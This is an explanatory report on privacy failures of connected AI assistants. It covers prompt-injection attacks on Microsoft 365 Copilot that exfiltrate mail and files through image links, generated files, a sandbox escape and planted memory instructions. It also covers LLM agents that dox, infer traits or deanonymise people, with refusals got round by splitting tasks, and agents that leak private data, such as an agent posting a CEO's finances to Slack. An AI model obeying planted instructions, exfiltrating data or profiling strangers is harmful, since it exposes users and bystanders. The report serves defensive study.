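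The classifier, the link filter and the list of permitted sites that failed in EchoLeak were ordinary software, and Microsoft could repair each of them. The boundary between an outsider's text and the organisation's data is harder to repair. An outsider has no permission to open an employee's files, but the model can open them with the employee's permissions and then act on the outsider's instructions. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to read protected files for it.

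*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), identifies the same sequence of failures. It recommends better filters and a stricter list of allowed sites. It also recommends separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt and making access depend on where each piece of text came from. CaMeL, a design by Google researchers, uses that last idea to restrict where private data can flow.

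Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Aim published it, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He also says administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

### Confidential mail in the wrong summaries

The next disclosure involved no attacker. Companies can attach a label such as "Confidential" to an email or document, then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros shows how the rule should work, using a confidential email about a made-up "Project Bunny" as an example. When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

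On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite such rules. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324 and blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. It was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. Its public notices left out how many organisations or emails were affected and when the faulty code went into use, according to TechInformed.

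According to DIGIT, Microsoft told the BBC that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact. The first statement is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves and kept them in their own folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that customers had used the labels to control what the AI could process, not to determine whether users had clearance, and that the AI processed the labelled emails anyway.

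TechRepublic has the stronger argument. Ordinary permissions already stop people from opening emails they have no right to see, so if that were the labels' only purpose, Copilot would not need a separate rule. A company has at least two reasons to want one. An attack like EchoLeak can steal only what enters the context window, so a working rule protects the most sensitive mail from it. The rule also prevents accidental disclosures. For example, a lawyer who has drafted a confidential settlement offer might ask Copilot to summarise her week for the whole department. She is entitled to read the offer, but her colleagues aren't, and she might not notice one sentence about it in a long summary.

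TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent email often includes the messages it answers, so Copilot presumably had access to whole conversations. The other people in those conversations could have labelled their messages correctly and still had no protection.

The rule that failed was meant to keep confidential stored mail from the model. Nobody has reported that the summaries reached the wrong person. Office365ITPros considers the exposure of drafts less serious, because their writers hadn't yet shared them with anyone, but finds it odd that Microsoft missed the problem in Sent Items. Confidential messages routinely end up in that folder, so testing the rule there would have been easy.

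### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: attacks with one click

The security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. The attack targeted Copilot's Enterprise Search, which indexes a user's email, calendar and files. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft website. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) notes that filters against fraudulent links were therefore unlikely to stop the attack.

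TechRadar lists three flaws that the attack combined. The first was that Copilot treated text in a link's address as a request from the user. A web address can carry extra information after the name of the page, such as the words someone typed into a search box, and the attacker put instructions there. The second was a race condition in how the browser displayed Copilot's answer. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The third was in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted sites and could be made to fetch an outside address, much as the Teams server had been in EchoLeak.

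SearchLeak was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because the user had to click a link, but the attacker no longer had to wait for the user to ask a useful question, since the link supplied one. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) lists login codes, email messages and meeting details among the things an attacker could steal. A login code sent by email is a second check on someone's identity, so an attacker who already has the password might use a stolen code to enter an account outside Microsoft.

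In EchoLeak, the model treated text in a stranger's email as instructions. The failure in SearchLeak came one step earlier, when the software accepted text from a link as if the user had typed it. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from retrieved content would have had no basis for refusing the request, because it arrived as the user's prompt.

Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) on its own servers in early June, before the disclosure, and customers didn't have to install anything, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, largely because the victim had to click. Some press reports gave scores of 7.5 or 10, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's entry and the US National Vulnerability Database's.

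Varonis had already used the same one-click method in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version, Copilot Personal. It reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026. SearchLeak showed that the method could also get past the additional protections in the workplace product.

In August 2026 Varonis reported CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot Personal. The company's researchers found weaknesses they could use by repeatedly asking Copilot about itself, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The attack again began with a click on a malicious link. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* (Blake, 2026) reports that Copilot then carried out the attacker's commands out of the user's sight and could reveal its own data and data from connected apps.

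Besides getting Copilot to treat text from a link as the user's own words, CoSnitch planted instructions in Copilot's memory that carried over into later conversations. Microsoft published its record of the flaw (CVE-2026-24301) on 18 August with a severity score of 8.8, having already fixed it on its servers (Lutra Security, *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). The attack appears to have been limited to the consumer version, so it says more about Microsoft's approach to assistants than about the safety of company files.

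### ReLeak: three more routes out

In September 2025, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers had found EchoLeak, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 it published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak.

All three attacks began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection failed to block any of the three. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

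**Images.** In the first attack, Copilot wrote confidential information into the address of an image. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers passed the information on to the attacker. As Antipov (2026) observes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (in Russian), this was much like the last step of SearchLeak, except that the victim no longer had to click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in early June but received the ReLeak reports from late July onwards, so the June fix evidently hadn't closed every route through Bing.

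**Generated files.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in the company's cloud storage. In the second attack, it saved a document with a link that contained confidential information. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and they contacted the link's address while doing so. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Closing the chat would not have stopped the transfer, and a safeguard that inspected only the chat's text would have missed it.

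Copilot can also write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. The researchers got past this restriction and had the program send confidential data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the attack worked on them.

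Each attack therefore broke two boundaries. The first separated untrusted email from the user's request, and it failed in the same way as in EchoLeak. The second was the list of sites from which the browser could load images, the separation between stored files and the outside internet, or the isolation of the sandbox, depending on the attack.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, four to seven weeks after Cato reported it. The fixes for files and images came on 11 and 15 November, 12 to 16 weeks after the reports. Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Until November, many of them had no way of knowing they were at risk.

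### Does every new feature add an exit?

Cato argues that each new ability Copilot gained became another way for data to leak. The attacks on the workplace product provide a rough test of this claim.

| Attack | What the victim did | Route out | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, passed on by a Teams server | Before disclosure in June 2025 |
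| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Clicked on a link | Web address, passed on by Bing | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Asked Copilot a question | Program contacting the attacker's server | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Asked Copilot a question | Link in a saved document, contacted by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, passed on by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

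The argument fits files and code well, and two other findings from 2026 support it. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) describes how a Word document broke out of Copilot's sandbox into Microsoft's cloud, a flaw discovered by the security company Rubrik. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how a malicious add-on in Copilot Cowork, a newer feature for delegating tasks, could send out any data the agent could reach, including mail and chat history.

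Images fit this pattern less well. Data could already leak through them in June 2025, and Microsoft was still closing a version of that leak in November 2026. The leak came from an old feature and the large number of Microsoft services that would forward a request. The generated-files attack combined a new feature, Copilot's ability to write documents, with background processing that would have been harmless if only employees had written the links.

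Counting the places where software contacts an address chosen by the model is a better guide to the risk than counting features. The model may put such an address in an answer, a file or a program. A feature that runs code adds many of these places unless its sandbox blocks all outside connections, while one that only rearranges text on the screen adds none.

The published attacks can't show how many ways to extract data remain, or whether Copilot is getting safer. Researchers tend to examine new features, and they write about the features that leak. They are also searching with better tools. Cato's team, for example, directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed why Copilot had refused and adjusted the next attempt. More discoveries in 2026 than in 2025 may partly reflect more thorough searching.

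The discoverers also have a commercial interest, since Cato, Varonis, Rubrik and PromptArmor all sell security products or services. In an account of EchoLeak, Ravia introduced the term "LLM scope violation" and then recommended Aim's own product as protection against it. Cato's judgment that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak deserves some caution for the same reason. The flaws themselves are well established, because Microsoft gave them catalogue numbers and changed its software in response.

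Cato told the news site BleepingComputer that it knew of no case of criminals using any of the ReLeak attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because a victim would have had little to notice. EchoLeak hid the malicious email from Copilot's list of sources, and the stolen data often left through Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft can look for signs of theft much more easily than its customers can, so its assurance about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than the absence of complaints. A Dutch privacy assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot examined a separate matter, Microsoft's handling of data for its own purposes.

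### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

Most of Microsoft's fixes blocked a way of getting data out of Copilot after someone had found it. In August 2026 the company began testing a control that limits what Copilot takes in. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) explains that administrators can now write a rule that prevents Copilot from using email sent from outside the organisation. Copilot then leaves such messages out of its searches and summaries, and tells users who ask about them that the information is restricted.

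The rule removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, exposure to untrusted content, at least for outside email. Because it checks only the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), clever wording in the email can't get around it. It would probably have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks when the malicious message came from an outside address. It was available as a preview while the ReLeak flaws were still unfixed.

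The rule would not have stopped SearchLeak, which used a link, and it wouldn't stop a message from a colleague's hijacked account or instructions in a shared document. It also has a serious drawback for some employees. A salesperson who wants Copilot to summarise a week of customer messages would get nothing useful, while an engineer who mostly writes to colleagues might hardly notice the change. Administrators can apply the rule to only some users, which makes this easier to manage.

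Microsoft leaves the control off by default and plans to release it fully in February 2027. Like the rule for confidential labels, it is a DLP rule, so it protects a company only if Copilot applies it to every message it should cover.

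## Web search used to identify and profile strangers

The attacks on Copilot reached private mail and files. A chatbot with web search can also expose someone by drawing only on public web pages. In that case, the person exposed is a bystander and probably won't find out that someone asked a chatbot about them.

Someone investigating a stranger can ask a chatbot to look up a published fact, such as a professor's office phone number. The chatbot can also infer a fact that no page states, such as the home city of a person who complains online about a local traffic rule, or link an anonymous account to its owner's name. Lookups mostly save time, while inference and linking can produce information that nobody had published.

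### Looking up stated facts

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, measured how much web access helps models look people up. In mid-2024 they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the names of ten leading universities and asked for the names, email addresses, phone numbers, office addresses and web pages of the computer science professors there. They tested the models without tools, with a search engine that returned short excerpts, and with both the search engine and the ability to open pages and follow links.

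Gemini refused every time. Without tools, Claude produced 1,384 names, and 795 were correct. When Claude could open web pages, it correctly named 612 professors and found email addresses for 94.6% of them and phone numbers for 62.4%. GPT-4o named 570 and found email addresses for 95.9% of them and phone numbers for 71.4%. The researchers asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any answer was right, so someone who asked only once would do worse. With search excerpts alone, looking up each person took about nine seconds and cost about two cents.

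Universities publish those details so that people can contact their staff, but home addresses are more sensitive. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the free web version of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, gave out private people's addresses after very short requests. In a test covering 33 people, ten answers contained a current home address, seven an old one and four a workplace, according to Bitdefender's *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker’s best friend*. Even an old address can do harm, because it may send an angry stranger to whoever lives there now.

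*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) connects these answers to data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal records. Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that Grok had also apparently posted the media personality's home address after he shared a photo of his vandalised lawn. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classes Grok's disclosures as harm that has already happened, not just a hazard.

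Even a fact that isn't sensitive can be useful to an attacker. Mireshghallah and Li obtained the cat's name through ChatGPT's deep research mode, which reads many pages before writing a report. That name could help someone get past a password-recovery question. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) lists guessing the answers to such questions as one way an attacker could use details from public profiles. Mireshghallah and Li also mention anecdotal reports of searches that revealed the former names of transgender people.

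### Inferring what nobody stated

Before they had web search, models could already infer personal facts from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commuter who complained about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the commuter in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them for eight attributes, including age, location and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these labels, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The researchers estimated that the model did the work 240 times as fast as human labellers and at a hundredth of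 the cost.

These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not with verified facts about the commenters. If a commenter misled the human labellers, the model could make the same mistake and still be marked correct. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to discuss their lives.

Later models made similar inferences from pictures. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in April 2025 people began uploading photos of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, whose new o3 and o4-mini models often identified the place correctly. Models have also inferred personal traits from only the ads people saw. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes a 2026 study that used more than 435,000 Facebook ads shown to 891 people, in which the models cost less than 1/200 as much as human analysts.

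An agent with web access can combine lookups with inference, using each fact it finds to decide what to search for next. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. The agent started with only each person's name and affiliation.

| Who searched | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
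| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues estimated that each profile cost less than $3. Models without web search produced only a few facts each, nearly all of them wrong, so the agent wasn't just recalling its training data. The researchers chose academics partly because they leave unusually detailed public records. The profiles also contained mistakes that a reader might not notice. At 93% accuracy, a list of 96 facts includes six or seven false ones, and the GPT-4.1 version averaged about 21. An employer who used such a profile to screen a job applicant could reject them for something another person did.

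### Linking an anonymous account to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. To know the right answers without exposing anyone, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person described, which cost $1 to $4 per profile.

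Of the 338 users, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and it correctly identified 67% of all the users (its recall).

An attacker can usually raise precision by naming someone only when the software gives the match a very high confidence score, but this lowers recall. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed precision. For example, "45% recall at 99% precision" means the attacker correctly identifies 45% of the people, and 1% of the names the attacker gives are wrong.

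In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 known LinkedIn profiles to their owners' Hacker News accounts, among about 89,000 candidates. They compared three methods. The oldest is based on a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
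| Matching of listed attributes, as in the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity between text summaries | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Similarity, then models choosing and checking a match | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Matching by similarity alone found plausible candidates, but a model that compared the details was much better at distinguishing the right person from someone with a similar career.

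### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong names

A larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble the target. If one candidate in 10,000 is similar enough to be mistaken for the target, a pool of 1,000 will usually contain no such person, but a pool of 89,000 will contain about nine. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues roughly extrapolate that it would be 45% with a million.

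Every person in that experiment had a matching account in the pool. Real attackers often don't know whether a match exists. Suppose an employer wants to find out which of 10,000 anonymous forum accounts belong to its staff, and 100 of them do. The software names the right employee for 50 of those accounts and the wrong employee for one. It also attaches an employee's name to 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, which adds 99 errors, so only 50 of the 150 names it gives are right.

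Lermen and colleagues express this as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+\pi\,\mathrm{FMR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPIR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of accounts that have a true match. TPR is the share of those accounts that the software names correctly, and FMR the share that it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match that get a name anyway. For the employer, this gives

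$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.01\times0.01+0.99\times0.01}=\frac{0.005}{0.015}\approx33\%.$$

If all 10,000 accounts had belonged to staff, the same software would have reached 98%. An employer who trusted that figure might discipline dozens of people for posts they didn't write.

Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the parts. They report that their method still achieves about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. To reach that precision, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. The figure is uncertain because the test included about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low an error rate.

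### How well this works on people who are hiding

Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other users. Even if it does, precision would fall, because with fewer true matches, the same number of wrong guesses would make up a larger share of the names the software gives.

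People who reveal more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

The researchers also tested the agent on transcripts of Anthropic's interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the count is uncertain, but these scientists really did expect anonymity.

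At least one chatbot seems to have linked a stage name to a person's legal name outside a research experiment. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that in early 2026 Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name became public only after Grok's answer, and that other AI scrapers then spread her details across the internet.

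### The argument that it was already public

A defender of these tools can argue that they reveal nothing secret, because the information was already on the open web, often posted by the person concerned, and a patient investigator could have found it. Lermen and colleagues partly agree, writing that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. There are also good reasons to look people up, such as checking a builder's record before paying a deposit, and if a chatbot refused, the user would often just turn to an ordinary search engine.

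A common argument is that the effort of gathering information used to protect people, an idea known as practical obscurity. If identifying one forum user takes an investigator three hours, identifying 338 takes about six months of full-time work. Few people would spend that long on strangers, but Lermen and colleagues ran all their agent experiments for less than $2,000. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that people can no longer rely on nobody spending hours or days investigating them. Copilot removed a similar protection inside companies when it made forgotten files easy to find.

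A second reply draws on contextual integrity. Chen and colleagues describe a university newsletter that announces scholarship winners. Its readers expect to learn who won, and the winners may be happy for them to know. A stranger who combines the announcement with a running club's results and a photo of the winner's street uses it for a purpose that neither the university nor the winner intended. Tianshi Li told Northeastern University that the risk extends to what people have already disclosed, and they can't go back and post more carefully.

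Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated a profile assembled from several sources as more invasive than a single inferred fact, and an inferred fact as more invasive than a directly stated one. But the respondents disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

The defence that the information is already public is fairly convincing for a professor's office number, which the university published for strangers to use. It is much less convincing when software links separate pieces of information about someone. An anonymous post about depression and its author's LinkedIn page may both be public, but the harm comes from the connection between them, which was not public until the software made it.

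### What refusals achieved

Providers could train their models to refuse requests about private people. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the researchers' requests to infer personal facts. Anthropic's models refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%, though many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence and may have come from a different safety filter.

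Chen and colleagues later measured how often models declined to profile the 30 computer scientists.

| Model | No web search | With web search | Deep research product | Researchers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | – | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Web search eliminated refusals in ordinary use. Without search, a model may have refused some requests only because it had no information about the person. A lack of information can't explain Gemini's results, however. Google's deep research product refused every request, but the same model refused only 3% when it ran inside the researchers' agent, which divided the work into smaller tasks.

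Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked GPT-4o and Claude to write emails requesting login details or money from a target. The models refused without web access, but with web search they wrote most of the emails and included details about the target.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can prevent deanonymisation. Their method is to summarise profiles, search for similar ones and rank the results. Each step looks like ordinary office work, so a provider that examined requests one at a time would have little reason to block any of them. Refusals could still stop a casual user who asks for a neighbour's address in a single message, which is the kind of request Grok answered.

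### What site owners can control

Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Kim and colleagues recommend that chatbots obey these files and that universities use them to protect staff details, but they didn't test the idea. Compliance is voluntary, and Mireshghallah and Li cite a public list that identifies AI crawlers that ignore the files.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that sites limit how quickly outsiders can download users' posts and restrict bulk exports. These limits would hinder an attacker who wants to identify thousands of people, but not a stalker who needs to read only one person's posts.

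A site could also remove identifying details before it publishes a post. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial Microsoft tool that deleted the places, names, dates and ages it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the facts that human readers had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 for the hardest. The tool can delete the word "Melbourne", but it leaves in "hook turn", a phrase that also reveals the city.

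Some site owners have built their own profiling tools. Weibo, a Chinese social network, has an AI search feature that summarises users' posts. According to Mireshghallah and Li, users discovered in April 2025 that searching for an account could reveal personal details about its owner, and some suspected that the feature also drew on private posts.

Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI services continued to show users' profiles, including phone numbers, after the users had deleted the original posts. When the researchers reported the problems to the platforms, some didn't reply and others only confirmed receipt. Two asked for details, and only one said it intended to address the issue.

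## Assistants that share too much when nobody attacks them

A connected chatbot can also expose its own user's private information while carrying out an ordinary request. In October 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, described how this had happened to him, according to a Business Insider account relayed in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026). Mac had used Grok Bot, an xAI product that runs personal agents, to set up a "CFO" agent that would write a monthly report on his bank accounts. The agent had read-only access to the accounts, and Mac told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents that he had named "My Personal Exec Team".

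On its first monthly run, Mac's AI agent posted a report on his personal finances to his company's Slack, under his name, in a channel called "Exec-team". The report gave his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses, including septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn. The head of product wrote to Mac, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance. When Mac confronted the agent, it accepted the blame and offered to delete the post, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*.

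### How a private report reached a work channel

The agent picked that channel because of the similar names. It could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) likewise traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

xAI's *Use the computer and apps* describes the arrangement. Every agent on an account uses the same computer, with the same files and signed-in browser sessions, and an app connected once is available to all of them. The Slack app posts as the user who connected it, so nobody has to invite a bot into a channel first. The CFO agent could therefore write anywhere in Slack that Mac could. xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, as updated in November 2026, warns users not to treat separate agents "as a security boundary". Someone who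 gives one agent the finances and another the office messages might easily assume that they are separate.

Read-only access prevented the agent from moving money but didn't limit where the agent could send what it read. The agent had two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out. It made this mistake without the third part, exposure to untrusted content.

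xAI suggests adding rules that make an agent ask before it sends or publishes anything. Such a rule might have saved Mac, although a busy person shown a request to post to "Exec-team" might well have approved it. After the incident he disconnected Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services.

Agents can also collect more data than they need. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all of the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords.

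### From surprise parties to shopping trips

Researchers began measuring such errors before agents were common. ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark that drew on contextual integrity, tested whether a model could keep a secret from the right people. In one task, the model reads about a meeting where only some participants know a secret, then assigns everyone tasks. It leaks if it reveals the secret to someone who shouldn't know, for example by reminding Alice to attend her own surprise party. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025), one of the benchmark's creators, gives leak rates of 95% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for GPT-4. Having the models reason step by step didn't help.

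PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models in a way that more closely resembles the work of real assistants. It expands a privacy norm into a short story, then into a record of what an agent has read and done so far. The model takes the next step, such as writing a message, and leaks if the message reveals the sensitive information. GPT-4 leaked in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

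AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents completing whole tasks on websites followed data minimisation, the principle that an agent should use only the personal information a task requires. The test covered only what the agents wrote. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all sometimes used or disclosed more than the task required.

A website can also record what a visitor clicks on. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, a study carried out partly at the browser company Brave, therefore looked for leaks in clicks and scrolling as well as typing. They wrote 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay, each with personal details mixed into the prompt. For example, someone looking for cheap glucose test strips might mention their diabetes, which is relevant to the purchase, and a recent divorce, which isn't. An agent could reveal the divorce by searching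 for test strips "for recently divorced women" or by clicking on a filter for divorce-party supplies.

The researchers ran each task with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in two agent frameworks, 1,080 runs in all. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. In one framework, Browser-Use, GPT-4o explicitly revealed irrelevant details on Amazon 905 times through its actions, or about ten times per task, and 182 times through typed text. The paper's headline finding, that agents reveal five times as much by acting as by typing, doesn't hold everywhere. On eBay, the same model and framework produced 58 disclosures through typing and 28 through actions.

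Commercial products have made cruder mistakes. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a September 2025 test in which Perplexity's Comet browser copied a user's conversation history into other companies' search boxes. Brave makes a competing browser with its own agent, so it stands to gain from such findings.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Mireshghallah reports that in half of the leaks in ConfAIde, the model stated that the information was private and then revealed it. Another 38% involved errors about who knew what, such as writing "as you know" to someone who didn't. OpenAI accidentally demonstrated a similar leak during a livestream in December 2024, when ChatGPT drafted a Secret Santa email that told everyone to keep their gifts a surprise but also listed who was giving what to whom.

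PrivacyLens tests this gap by presenting the same case as a question and as a task. Models that correctly said a person shouldn't receive certain information still sent it to that person when acting for a user. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites both benchmarks as evidence that models disclose information even when they show they understand that they shouldn't.

One likely reason is that a direct question, such as whether a hiring manager should see a candidate's background check, already identifies the sensitive item and the recipient. An agent has to notice the problem by itself, among dozens of documents, while trying to write a complete and useful message. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GPT-6 Astra. A recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and the agent found a background-check record in the files and passed it on to the hiring manager.

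A company that tests an assistant by asking it questions about privacy will therefore overestimate how well it protects private information. The company would learn more by giving the assistant a mailbox of invented secrets and some routine work, then reading everything it sends.

Mireshghallah doubts that better models will close the gap. She argues that developers optimise for completing tasks, and that results on ConfAIde have stayed nearly flat while scores in coding and mathematics rose. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on office tasks and found that they violated privacy at rates from 15.8% to 50.9%. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, but the correlation was moderate (0.40), so some informative models leaked less than others.

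### The agents of 2026

Guo and colleagues tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and PayPal. Each task has a list of facts that certain people shouldn't receive, and the agent can finish the task without disclosing any of them. A task counts as a leak if at least one of these facts reaches someone who shouldn't receive it. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations of model and framework.

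| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
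| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All these agents did their tasks well, and they differed much more in how often they leaked information than in how many tasks they completed. Claude Opus 5 leaked about a third as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its completion rate was only two points lower, so an agent can evidently leak much less without becoming much less useful. The framework matters too, since moving Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its leak rate by 11 points.

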